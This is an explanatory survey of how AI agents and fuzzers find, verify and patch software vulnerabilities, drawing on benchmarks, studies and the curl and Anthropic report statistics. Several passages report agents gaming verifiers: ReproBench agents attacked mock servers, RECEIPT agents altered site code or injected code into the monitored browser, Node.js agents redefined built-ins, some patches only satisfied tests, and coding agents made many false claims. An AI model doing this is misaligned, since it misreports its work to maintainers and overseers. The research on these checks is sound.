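Hou and colleagues' system, Revelio, uses one model to guess at bugs and another to confirm them. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each source file and proposes possible memory bugs. The system merges duplicates, discards guesses about other kinds of flaw, and looks up which of the project's harnesses contain the suspicious function. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tries to write an input that triggers each of the most promising bugs. It can run its inputs and read the sanitizer's output between attempts. Revelio reruns each submitted input in a new process and reports a vulnerability only if the sanitizer raises an alarm there too.

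Because of the rerun, a model can't succeed by misreading a log or reporting an old crash. The rerun also limits the harm from wrong guesses in the first stage, so the cheap model can make many guesses. In the main experiment, the cheap model made up to five guesses per file, and the stronger model had five attempts at each guess it received.

Hou and colleagues tested Revelio on seven projects picked at random from OSS-Fuzz, which had been fuzzing them for five to eight years. The projects ranged from 25,000 to 911,000 lines of code. Revelio found 19 previously unknown memory vulnerabilities for about $300 in total, or $16 each, and typically needed about an hour per project. The researchers validated all 19 by hand before reporting them, and maintainers fixed ten within about two weeks. The $16 covers the models but not the manual validation or the harnesses that other people had already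 written.

One of the finds shows how a simple bug can survive so much fuzzing. It had been in OpenEXR, a library for high-quality images, for ten years. OpenEXR stores a list of text entries in compressed form, and each entry begins with a number that takes up one byte, or two if the previous entry was longer than 255 bytes. In the two-byte case, the code reads both bytes without checking that the entry contains them. To trigger the error, a file has to pass all the earlier checks and then contain a very long entry followed by an almost empty one, which random changes rarely produce.

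For a comparison with known answers, Hou and colleagues used 100 memory bugs from CyberGym without their descriptions. They told Revelio and three general-purpose coding agents only which file contained the bug:

| System | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Known bugs found, of 100 | Claims that failed the check | Model cost per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 175 | 69 | 0% | $9.10 |
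| Claude Code | 55 | 53 | 49% | $16.20 |
| Codex | 39 | 39 | 60% | $8.96 |
| Sorcar | 31 | 31 | 28% | $6.27 |

The cost per vulnerability does not show total spending. Multiplying it by the number of vulnerabilities found gives about $1,590 for Revelio, $890 for Claude Code, $350 for Codex and $190 for Sorcar. Revelio found more than three times as many vulnerabilities as Claude Code for less than twice the money. It also found more than Codex and Sorcar, but it spent more in total and slightly more per vulnerability. The extra spending is still useful to someone who wants as many bugs as possible, because the other agents had stopped searching.

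Revelio's 0% rate of false claims was almost guaranteed, because it reports only what a sanitizer has confirmed, and the researchers counted a claim as false if it failed such a check. The other agents' rates are more informative. Those agents were also instructed to confirm each guess with an input, yet between 28% and 60% of their claims failed when the researchers ran the check independently.

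In a smaller experiment, Hou and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 for every step and changed only how the search was organised. With a short request, the model found six vulnerabilities, and a third of its claims were false. With detailed instructions to list its guesses first and then test them, it found 11, and 31% of its claims were false. The full Revelio system found 14 with no false claims, cut the cost per find from $16.74 to $8.43, and raised the share of known bugs found from 60% to 80%.

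All versions searched for the same type of bug with the same model, so neither the choice of C code nor a better model can explain the improvement. The full system also forces the model to go through every file and to finish guessing before it starts confirming, so the improvement does not come from the sanitizer alone. The experiment suggests that a good verifier helps much more when a program forces the model to use it than when the model is only instructed to.

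### Two searchers and one crash pipeline

Google runs both a fuzzer and an AI agent on V8, so the two can be compared in ordinary use. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) examined their reports from April to September 2026. The fuzzer, Fuzzilli, generates JavaScript programs and was designed for engines like V8. It runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing new code within hours. The agent, Big Sleep, runs once a day, reviews the latest code changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds.

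Both send their test cases to ClusterFuzz, the Google system that sorts crashes and files bug reports. The same software therefore processes the finds of both, and a difference between them should come mostly from how they search. Which one is ahead depends on what one counts:

| Count | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports typed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
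| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep leads in the first row partly because it initially reported many problems with V8's configuration, such as a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings that didn't work properly. These were real bugs but had little effect on security. Counting only reports classified as vulnerabilities removes most of them and puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

That lead is also misleading because many of the reports are duplicates. ClusterFuzz recognises a repeated crash by its *signature*, which it derives from the functions that were running when the program crashed. If the same bug causes a crash by a slightly different route, the signature changes and ClusterFuzz files a second report. Groß describes a Fuzzilli report from May 2026 that no developer looked at. ClusterFuzz closed it the same day because the test case had stopped working, most likely after someone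 fixed the same bug under another report.

Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if developers had made at least one change to fix it and had not marked the report as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. By this measure, 37 of Fuzzilli's 178 reports (21%) and 45 of Big Sleep's 95 (47%) were actionable. Groß calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. He did not compare cost, because neither system had been tuned to find bugs cheaply.

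Only 25% of the specific bugs the two systems reported overlapped, although Groß warns that this way of counting tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers fix a bug soon after the first report, before the other system can find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, Groß estimated that both systems could find about 60% of them.

How much Fuzzilli adds to Big Sleep depends on which overlap figure is closer to the truth. Suppose the overlap is the share of all distinct bugs that both systems found. At 25%, Big Sleep's 45 finds and Fuzzilli's 37 make about 66 distinct bugs, 21 of which only Fuzzilli found. At 60%, the total is about 51, and Fuzzilli adds only six. In both cases, Google would miss some vulnerabilities if it turned either system off, and Groß recommends using both.

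A fuzzer and an AI agent that share a verifier can confirm only the kinds of failure it recognises, but the verifier doesn't affect which of those failures each one reaches. Fuzzilli can try huge numbers of strange programs that nobody would think of writing, while Big Sleep can read a code change and work out what would break it. V8 is an unusually hard test for the agent because few programs have a fuzzer as specialised as Fuzzilli. On software with a weaker fuzzer, an agent would probably find a larger share of the bugs by itself.

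### Giving credit for any crash

Most benchmarks accept only the bug that their designers had in mind. Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) first scored *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* that way, but switched to counting every distinct crash after noticing that models often triggered other bugs. The benchmark has 77 challenges from 43 open-source projects. In each, the model receives the source code and a harness but no description of any flaw, and has 30 minutes and up to 100 turns to crash the program in as many ways as it can. It can't run a fuzzer on the copy used for scoring, because the result would then depend on how long it fuzzed rather than how well it understood the code.

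To tell crashes apart, the benchmark uses a signature that consists of the type of error and up to three function names. For the image reader described earlier, it might look like this:

```
heap-buffer-overflow|copy_pixels|read_image
```

An input counts only if it produces the same crash signature in three consecutive runs and the crash isn't in the harness itself. These rules remove many false finds, but they also reject some real ones. In one case, infinite recursion overflowed a program's stack at a different point in the call cycle each time, so the signature kept changing and the crash didn't count.

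The number of signatures can also differ from the number of bugs, because one bug that a program can reach by two routes may have two signatures, and two bugs of the same type in the same functions would share one. Only a person could reliably tell which crashes come from the same bug, and Sheng and colleagues considered it impractical to do this for every crash. To limit the effect of miscounting, they count at most three signatures per challenge, each worth one to five points depending on the challenge's difficulty.

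| Model | Challenges with a crash, of 77 | Score, of 579 | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | 196 | $193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 156 | $253 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 58 | $43 |

The maximum of 579 makes the scores look worse than they are. Sheng and colleagues set the difficulty from these same three models' results and gave the most points to the 13 challenges that no model solved. Those challenges account for 195 points, so no model in the test could have scored more than 384. This circularity doesn't affect the number of challenges with a crash, which is the better figure to compare. Each of the 13 unsolved challenges contains a confirmed bug that all three models missed.

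Sonnet cost more than Opus because it nearly always used all its turns. Opus often stopped early, after a median of 51 turns, despite instructions to search as thoroughly as possible. On the easier challenges, Sonnet scored slightly higher because it kept looking for more crashes after finding the first. Part of the score therefore depends on how long a model keeps searching, which the software around the model can extend by restarting it.

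As with Fuzzilli and Big Sleep, the weaker searcher still contributed finds of its own. Sonnet crashed four programs that Opus did not, bringing the number of solved challenges to 64. Each model had only one run per challenge, so a second run of Opus might also have solved some of those four.

Only 45 of the 77 challenges come from memory-safety bugs. The other 32 include programs that try to allocate far too much memory, stop at an internal check or fail to handle an error. The points for a crash depend on how many of the three models caused one and how many different crashes they found, not on what an attacker could do with it. A model can therefore earn as many points by making a program try to allocate too much memory as by making it write outside a buffer.

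## Why a confirmed crash may still not be a vulnerability that matters

A sanitizer only detects whether the program made an illegal memory access. A maintainer who receives the report still has to determine whether an attacker can cause the access, whether the bug is already known, how much harm it does, and whether anyone could build an exploit from it. These factors are largely independent, so a bug may be new and easy to trigger yet harmless, or dangerous but already fixed.

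### Reachability

The image reader's missing check would trigger a sanitizer in both programs described earlier, but only the mail program lets a stranger choose the image.

*OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a search tool that deals with part of this question before any model looks for bugs. The tool lists the functions that accept outside data, such as file readers and web request handlers, then follows the calls from those functions through the program. In OpenSSL, this reduced 15,232 functions to 390. A model then examined the 390 and judged 49 to be exposed to attackers. Another of the model's categories is for unsafe code that no user input reaches.

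The filter can wrongly keep a function because a chain of calls leads to it, even though no input could carry the harmful values along that chain, as with the four-byte reader that BMC-Agent rejected. It can also miss code that attackers can reach, because C programs often call functions through pointers, and a tool that reads source code can easily overlook those calls. The filter probably discarded some reachable code here, since 390 functions is a small number for a library that other programs call in many different ways.

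### Duplicates

Search systems usually recognise duplicates by crash signatures, as ClusterFuzz does. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) gives a typical recipe, which uses the sanitizer's name, the type of crash and the top three functions on the stack, the list of functions that were running. Before taking the top three, the system removes functions that belong to the sanitizer or the C library, along with file paths and address offsets that vary between builds. For the image reader, the stack might look like this:

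```
#0 __asan_memcpy
#1 copy_pixels     image.c:88
#2 read_image      image.c:41
#3 show_preview    mail.c:210
```

The signature would then be:

```
AddressSanitizer | heap-buffer-overflow | copy_pixels | read_image | show_preview
```

Without the cleaning step, the first name would be the sanitizer's version of `memcpy`, the standard function for copying memory, which appears in crashes from many unrelated bugs. For example, the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) lists a flaw in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP under a title that places the overflow in `sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc`, one of the sanitizer's files.

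As in FuzzingBrain-Bench, such signatures can split one bug into two or merge two bugs into one. If the mail program also reads pictures when it prints a message, the same missing check produces a second signature ending in `print_message`. Longer signatures split more bugs and shorter ones merge more, so no length is right for every program.

The same bug can even cause different types of crash. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes a bug in which a program fails to check for a negative length. Two records of this bug have almost nothing in common. One contains an ASan error about a negative size, while the other, from a 32-bit build, shows the program running out of memory.

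Counting CVE numbers, which the public register of vulnerabilities assigns to its entries, does not avoid the problem. At least four findings on Anthropic's list have two CVE numbers each, including the one in FreeRDP.

### Severity and exploitability

Curl grades its vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and its maintainers informally use a fifth grade, "lower than LOW". Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026) gives an example. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and curl wrongly accepted certain certificates if the site's name began with a dot. The internet's normal system for looking up names doesn't allow such a name, so an attack would require an unusual local configuration and an impostor server with a suitable certificate. The maintainers fixed the bug and added tests, but did not request a CVE number.

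The person who reported the bug appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, and in June 2026 MITRE sided with curl. Stenberg objects to the work a CVE number would create, because curl has about thirty billion installations and each new number makes security teams around the world check and update their software. The bug was a mistake in curl's logic, not a memory error, but the same reasoning applies to a crash that needs equally unlikely conditions.

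Models can estimate severity fairly well. When professional reviewers examined 198 of Mythos Preview's reports for Carlini and colleagues, they chose the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, objects that these figures do not show how often the model flagged code that was fine. Agreement was weaker in a larger batch. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be high or critical, so they downgraded about three in ten of the real ones.

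A bug can be serious even if an attacker can't use it to take control. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, which is serious by itself for a company network. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor that could let a malicious customer write outside the permitted memory of the host computer. Carlini and colleagues expected that crashing the host would be easy, but Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit. That failure is weak evidence of safety, since a stronger model or a patient expert might succeed. No test can show that a bug is unexploitable in the way that a crash shows that a bug exists.

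### Passing the check with the wrong result

A search can also produce a genuine crash that isn't the one the tester was looking for, most often because a different bug caused it. CyberGym tries to exclude these crashes by running each input on the versions before and after the repair, as described earlier. This works if the repair is the only relevant difference between the two versions, but the later version may also include other fixes.

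Ding and Wu found such a case in HarfBuzz, a library that arranges letters on a page. The task concerned a table that substitutes one letter shape for another, but the model GLM-5.3 triggered an unchecked index in the code for a particular font format. The later version also happened to fix that index, so the input crashed only the earlier version and passed the check.

Ding and Wu then reviewed all 1,286 inputs that GLM-5.3 had used to pass CyberGym's check, mostly with the help of a language model. They concluded that 89 had triggered the wrong bug and that 10 lacked enough evidence to tell. Counting these 99 as failures lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Many of the mismatches came from tasks whose description, repair and crash report disagreed. In those tasks, 50 of 234 passing inputs (21%) triggered the wrong bug, compared with 39 of 1,052 (3.7%) in the others. Ding and Wu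 acknowledge that their verdicts still need independent validation.

Ding and Wu judged that the repair had left at least part of the flaw in place in 217 of the 1,507 tasks. When a repair is incomplete, the comparison can also reject correct inputs.

Such errors do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because a model learns from every wrong verdict. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes how Xiaomi trained a model to reproduce known bugs, therefore replaces the comparison with a match against the original sanitizer report. An input succeeds only if it causes the same type of error with the same project function at the top of the stack. The model's instructions name that type and function. SEC-bench, by Lee and colleagues, likewise requires the sanitizer error from the original bug report. Matching against a report takes almost no computing and always gives the same verdict on the same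 crash report, but it has the weaknesses of any signature. The check in *MiMo-V2.6* would accept a different overflow in `copy_pixels` and reject the right bug if it surfaced in another function.

An agent can also change the target. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the CVE number of a flaw in the built-in software of an internet-connected device and required them to find the software, run it on an ordinary computer and trigger the flaw. In 45.3% of 450 runs, the agent simulated the vulnerability instead, for example by writing a mock server and attacking that. Such an attack could succeed without showing anything about the device. *ReproBench* therefore gave no credit for the last two stages of a run unless the agent used the real program. Under that rule, only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw came close to full marks for triggering the flaw.

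*RECEIPT* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a search for web flaws that let an attacker run code in another person's browser. Some agents altered the site's source code or stored data. Others put the attack code directly into the browser the verifier was monitoring, so the code never passed through the site. A third group found "attacks" that could harm only the attacker. The verifier accepted all three because it checked whether the code had run, but not how the code reached the browser or whose browser it was.

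For memory bugs, a simple defence against altered builds is to accept only the input file from the agent. The server in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* copies that file into a fresh container with its own sanitizer build and no network connection, so changes the agent makes to its copy of the software don't affect the check. The server ignores timeouts and memory leaks, and a separate program replays every saved input after the session.

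Reproducing a crash in a fresh copy of the harness does not rule out inputs that no user could send, because a faulty harness will still produce false crashes. Korda and Evron have a model play an attacker who has only a browser, with no administrator's password and no access to the server's files. A finding counts only if it harms someone other than the attacker. These limits suit web applications. A video decoder would need different limits, starting with who can supply a file.

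### Precision as outsiders measured it

The best test of a batch of reports is the judgement of someone who did not produce them. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, use this as their measure of correctness. They count a result as correct if its recipient or an independent reviewer accepts it. Their survey and Anthropic's and curl's own figures give a very wide range:

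| Reports | Who judged them | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All reports to curl, first half of 2025 | Curl's maintainers | about 5% |
| All reports to curl, spring 2026 | Curl's maintainers | 15 to 16% |
| Reports by XBOW, a commercial AI agent, to June 2025 | The organisations that received them | 72% of 886 |
| Mythos Preview's findings rated high or critical, May 2026 | Mostly security firms working for Anthropic | 90.6% of 1,752 |
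| Reviewed findings of all Anthropic's models, November 2026 | Security firms working for Anthropic | 94.2% of 6,376 |
| Reports to wolfSSL, an encryption library, 2026 | wolfSSL | 97% |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. The curl figures cover reports from anyone, with or without AI, and count only what the maintainers accept as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's figures cover one company's findings and count any bug that the reviewers consider real. That includes bugs already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, either because the project doesn't try to defend against them or because input rarely reaches the affected code. A finding can therefore count as a true positive even if the maintainer judges it neither new nor reachable. The choice of what to count can change the percentage greatly, as in the November scan of curl described earlier, where nearly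 all the findings were bugs but few were vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's percentages don't measure ASan's precision, because the published findings include forged certificates, faulty logins and database attacks, which ASan cannot check. That may be why about one in ten of the findings reviewed in May were wrong, unlike the earlier Firefox reports.

Most of the findings have had no outside review. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that as of May, firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates, leaving 21,119 unreviewed. By November they had reviewed 6,376, but the models had produced 37,966, so 31,590 were still unreviewed. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look severe, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample, and precision among the rest could be higher or lower.

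### From invalid reports to too many valid ones

In May 2025, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that the project still hadn't received one valid report made with AI help, and announced that it would immediately ban anyone who submitted worthless AI-written reports. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the statement on his weblog. Curl was then paying rewards for genuine vulnerabilities, and according to Stenberg it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them since 2019. Rewards give people a reason to send in guesses, and the project ended the scheme on February 1, 2026.

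In a conference talk that same month, Stenberg described the worthless reports but also AI tools that had found flaws other tools had missed (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

By April the worthless reports had largely stopped. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to its 2024 level, before the wave of bad reports, and more of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs. Curl also received very detailed duplicates. Earlier that month, in a post that Willison quotes, Stenberg described spending hours a day on what had become a "plain security report tsunami".

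A rough calculation shows why better reports didn't reduce the maintainers' work. In 2025 curl received about two reports a week, or 20 in ten weeks. If 5% were vulnerabilities, that is one vulnerability and 19 other reports. In spring 2026 curl received about twice as many reports, and at 15%, 40 reports contain six vulnerabilities and 34 others. Although precision had tripled, the maintainers had more reports to reject and six times as many vulnerabilities to repair and announce.

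curl ended its rewards at about the same time as the models improved, so its figures alone can't show which change got rid of the bad reports. Stenberg informally asked other projects, and more than twenty, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. They can't all have cancelled a reward scheme that winter, so better models probably explain most of the improvement.

The June 2026 release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Since October 26, the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that others can help assess them. This gives attackers earlier notice of these flaws.

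### Where the work piles up

In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, concludes that progress is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch vulnerabilities, rather than by how quickly they can find them.

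At that point Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical bugs from its own scans of open-source software, and developers had patched 75 of them. Another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities had yet to be reported. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A patch for a bug of this severity took two weeks on average. The number of patches was low partly because many of the reports were only weeks old.

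Six months later the backlog was still there. Counting all severities, developers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported bugs (6%) by May and 629 of 5,087 (12%) by November. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes and found that the share of fixed bugs varies widely:

| Source of the reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 94% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 71% |
| Syzbot, an automatic fuzzer for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 26% |
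| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 5% |

The syzbot figure covers 2019 to 2023, so even before language models were adding reports, large batches of automatic reports were arriving faster than people could fix the bugs. Anthropic's two rows suggest that outside review helps, but the reviewed bugs were also more severe, and Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to how a report arrives.

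Keles (2026), in *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, explains from a tester's perspective why bug reports are easier to check than fixes. Keles, a software testing researcher, filed more than 500 bug reports in a month and could check most of them personally, because a short example shows what the program should do and what it does instead. A fix is much harder to judge because it may take one line or several hundred, many different fixes are possible, and the simplest one may repair only the example in the report.

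### A crash that disappears

The obvious way to check a patch is to run the PoC again. If the sanitizer reports no error, the patch has removed that crash. In the image reader, a patch that rejects only files with exactly five thousand surplus pixels would pass this check, but a file with five thousand and one would still overflow the block. Deleting the line that copies the pixels would stop every overflow, but the program would no longer show any pictures. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) calls such checks complete but not sound, in the sense defined earlier, because a patch can pass every replay while the flaw remains reachable by another path.

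In a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined patches that had passed all the automatic checks. They found that 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) were wrong, as were 26 of 57 (46%) from a second simple method. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but made the library produce wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The systems of Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits had lower error rates, 16% and 21%. The more accurate systems used additional checks, such as replaying several different PoCs or fuzzing the program again after the repair.

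Testers can check whether a patch breaks the program and whether the flaw survives it. *PatchBench* (2026) checks that a patched program still gives the right results for harmless inputs, and reports that leaving out this check would have raised the share of tasks counted as solved by 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points, depending on the system. *P2Patch* (2026) has an agent attack each accepted patch to find surviving flaws. The agent got past accepted patches in 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities. Each successful attack becomes another test that the next patch has to pass.

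*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes a 2026 test by the password-manager company 1Password. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious vulnerabilities in programs such as Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. All six had become public within the previous few months, so the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training. Some runs allowed a single attempt, while others let the model test its patch and improve it. The researchers also varied how much correct information the instructions contained. Both models then graded the patches, and a separate step excluded runs in which a model had tried to look up the official fix.

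A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix the original. Their evidence for this broad claim is thin, since they chose six vulnerabilities with complicated fixes.

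People also write incomplete patches. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. The best figure they give for AI comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, where developers reversed only 0.53% of the fixes. But developers usually reverse a patch because it breaks something, so this rate may miss patches that leave part of a flaw in place without breaking anything.

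## Checks built for one class of flaw or one program

A web server meant to send only the pictures in one folder has a *path traversal* flaw if a specially written request can make it send any file on the machine. The server reads and sends the file without any illegal memory access, so a sanitizer doesn't report the flaw. A tester can still check for it automatically by putting random text in a file outside the folder and seeing whether that text appears in a reply.

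This rule is narrower than the universal rules about memory, but a tester can write it once and apply it to any number of requests. Testers have built similar checks for other classes of flaw and for individual programs.

### Planted markers

Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, present LLMVD.js. It searches for four classes of flaw in packages for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Each class has its own evidence of success:

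| Flaw | What goes wrong | What the verifier looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | The package opens a file outside the permitted folder | The contents of a prepared file in the output |
| Code injection | The package runs part of its input as JavaScript | A call to a marker function |
| Command injection | The package passes part of its input to the operating system as a command | A trace, such as a new file, that only the injected command would leave |
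| Prototype pollution | Input changes the template from which other JavaScript objects inherit | A property on an object that nobody gave it |

Several agents share the work, all using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. One lists suspicious places in the code, and another discards those that outside input can't reach. A third works out what an input would have to look like, and the last writes a test program and runs it. A test succeeds only if it produces the marker, regardless of the model's output. Running the models costs about nine cents per package on average.

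Ni and colleagues then reviewed by hand the proofs of concept that had passed the automatic check:

| Packages | Tested | Passed the check | Valid on review | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | 517 | 490 | 433 | 88% |
| Private collection with known vulnerable code | 259 | 256 | 244 | 95% |
| Released or updated in December 2025 | 260 | 84 | 36 | 43% |

Memorization of published flaws probably explains little of the system's high scores. When Ni and colleagues renamed the variables and removed the comments in 143 benchmark packages, the system produced valid proofs for 107 of them, compared with 108 before.

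The check was much less reliable on the new packages, most likely because fewer of them had a flaw. Every package in the first two rows contains vulnerable code, but Ni and colleagues chose the new ones by matching simple text patterns, such as a call to a function that runs text as code. Such calls are often harmless. If a package has no flaw, an agent can pass only by exploiting a weakness in the check. This is the earlier problem of a small *p*, where wrong results make up a larger share of what a verifier accepts. The review was also strict, and Ni and colleagues think it rejected some real flaws.

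A marker proves that the effect occurred, but not that an attacker could have caused it. In the first two rows, 69 proofs passed the check but failed the review. In 34, the agent had given the package JavaScript's root object as an input, which an attacker normally can't do. In 20, the agent had created the flaw itself by imitating a missing part of the environment, for example by redefining a built-in function. Another 11 called internal code that outsiders can't reach. The other four relied on unlikely files or settings, or on an outside program such as a browser.

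One remedy is to keep the agent away from the program it attacks. In Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, the agent can reach the target only over a network. A small trusted program creates a new secret for each challenge and then checks one ability:

- To prove that it can read files, the agent must return a secret stored in a file on the target.
- To prove that it can write files, it must get a given secret into a particular file.
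- To prove that it can run code, it must make the target run a script that records the secret.
- To prove that it can make the target contact other machines, it must have the target, and not itself, deliver the secret to a listener.

The agent has almost no chance of guessing the secret, and it can't redefine the target's functions from outside. The checks also work for more than one class of flaw, since a memory error and a command injection can both let an attacker run code. But they depend on a realistic copy of the target. If whoever sets up the copy forgets to turn on the login, the agent can pass without finding a flaw, so Shakevsky and colleagues review every environment by hand. The checks don't cover attacks that run in another person's browser, because the attacker may control the code there.

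A scan of 50 widely used systems produced 17,574 candidates. Of these, 1,212 passed a preliminary test that makes the program crash when it breaks the rule being checked, and 510 passed a test of what an attacker could do. The team selected 100 findings for manual review and had received 12 CVE numbers by publication, so outsiders had confirmed only a small share.

### Jazzer's detectors for Java

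Java is a memory-safe language, so a fuzzer for it needs to look for something other than memory errors. The slide deck *Fuzzing Java with Jazzer* (jug.ch, 2022) cites ASan as the model for the bug detectors in Jazzer, a Java fuzzer. The detectors monitor *sinks*, functions that can do harm if an attacker controls their input, such as the one that starts another program.

Jazzer raises an alarm when a program tries to run a command whose name begins with the marker "jazze". Ordinary programs don't do this, so the name must have come from the fuzzer's input. In the Apache Tika case described earlier, Team Atlanta's input had to make the file parser contact a particular web address, which another detector recognises. The detectors can also guide the fuzzer by measuring how close the text at the sink is to the marker, much as coverage did with the letters of "HI!".

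In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Jazzer on 54 known vulnerabilities, running 50 copies of it for 24 hours on each harness. Jazzer triggered only eight. It never reached the sink for 25 others, and for the remaining 21 it reached the sink without triggering the detector. In 18 of those 21, the input had to meet complicated conditions, such as forming an XML document that contained the right types of object.

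Their own system, GONDAR, adds two kinds of agent to Jazzer. One reads the code leading to a sink and writes inputs that reach it. The other takes an input that reaches the sink and tries to change it so that it sets off a detector. GONDAR triggered 41 of the 54 for $3,051, slightly less than the $3,264 that fuzzing alone cost. Both used Jazzer's detectors, so the improvement came from the search.

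*Jazzer* (Toffalini, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fuzzer of the same name tested 205 Java projects on OSS-Fuzz over three years and found 1,217 security issues that developers confirmed and fixed. The fuzzer also reports unhandled errors and endless loops, so its detectors account for only part of that total.

A detector misses any flaw its rule doesn't cover. According to the 2022 slides, the command detector did not yet consider a command's arguments, so it would have missed an attacker who could change only those. Such an attacker might still do serious damage, for example by making a harmless copying program overwrite an important file.

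### Comparing two programs

A tester who doesn't know the right output can run two programs that should agree and look for a difference. fanf (2025) describes a common form of this, *differential testing*. The programmer writes a second version of a component that is simpler and more obviously correct, though perhaps slow, and runs both on the same operations.

If a standard allows exactly one right answer and two programs give different ones, at least one must be wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, so someone has to read the standard or work out the answer another way. A third program may agree with one of them, but its programmer may have misread the same sentence of the standard. Even if all the programs agree, they may share a mistake.

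Cryptographic libraries suit the method well. A hash function turns a message into a short fingerprint, and its standard fixes every bit of the result, so if two libraries produce different hashes for the same message, at least one has a bug. Some digital signatures, however, contain a random number, so two correct libraries will sign the same message differently, and comparing the signatures directly would give a false alarm every time. A tester should instead check whether each library accepts the other's signature.

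A difference between two parsers can be dangerous even if the standard permits both readings. If a company's mail filter finds no attachment in a message but the employee's mail program finds one, an attacker can get a file past the filter.

A compiler can be checked against the original program, because the compiled version should do the same thing. Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, had AI models write a fuzzer that generates random programs, compiles them and tests whether their behavior changes. In three days it found 40 programs that ptxas, a compiler for Nvidia's chips, translated wrongly. A week later the total was about 80, though some probably share a cause. Because ptxas is closed-source, Lebar couldn't fix each bug before looking for the next, so the AI kept changing the fuzzer to avoid bugs already found.

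The comparison is valid only if the original program contains no undefined operations, like those UBSan detects in C, because a compiler may translate them in any way. The model decided which instruction sequences were safe to generate, and a mistake in that decision would have made a correct compiler look faulty.

Lebar also tried searching without this check. Agents that read the source code of LLVM's compiler for AMD chips reported a bug every four minutes, at a time when the fuzzer needed hours for each new one. The bugs they reported were less serious on average, and some reports were wrong, whereas every bug the fuzzer found was a demonstrable mistranslation. But one of the most worrying bugs of the project was among the thirty or so agent reports that Lebar had examined. The compiler split a write that should happen all at once into two. The compiled program gives the right result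 nearly every time, so comparing results would hardly ever detect the error.

Reading the code cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, compared with roughly $1,000 for a few days of fuzzer work on a similar pricing plan. Lebar would still skip the fuzzer next time if the budget allowed. That is a reasonable choice for someone who can tell real compiler bugs from false ones.

### Stated properties

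A tester can also state a property that every output should have. After sorting a list, for instance, no number should be smaller than the one before it. *Property-based testing* generates many inputs and searches for one whose output violates the property. A property needn't determine the whole output, so it is often easier to write than a second program.

A common property is that decoding an encoded value returns the value:

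decode(encode(*x*)) = *x* for every valid *x*

The following Python program stores a list of words as one line of text, with commas between the words. The test uses Hypothesis, a library that generates the lists:

```python
def encode(words): return ",".join(words)
def decode(line):  return line.split(",")

@given(lists(text()))
def test_round_trip(words):
    assert decode(encode(words)) == words
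```

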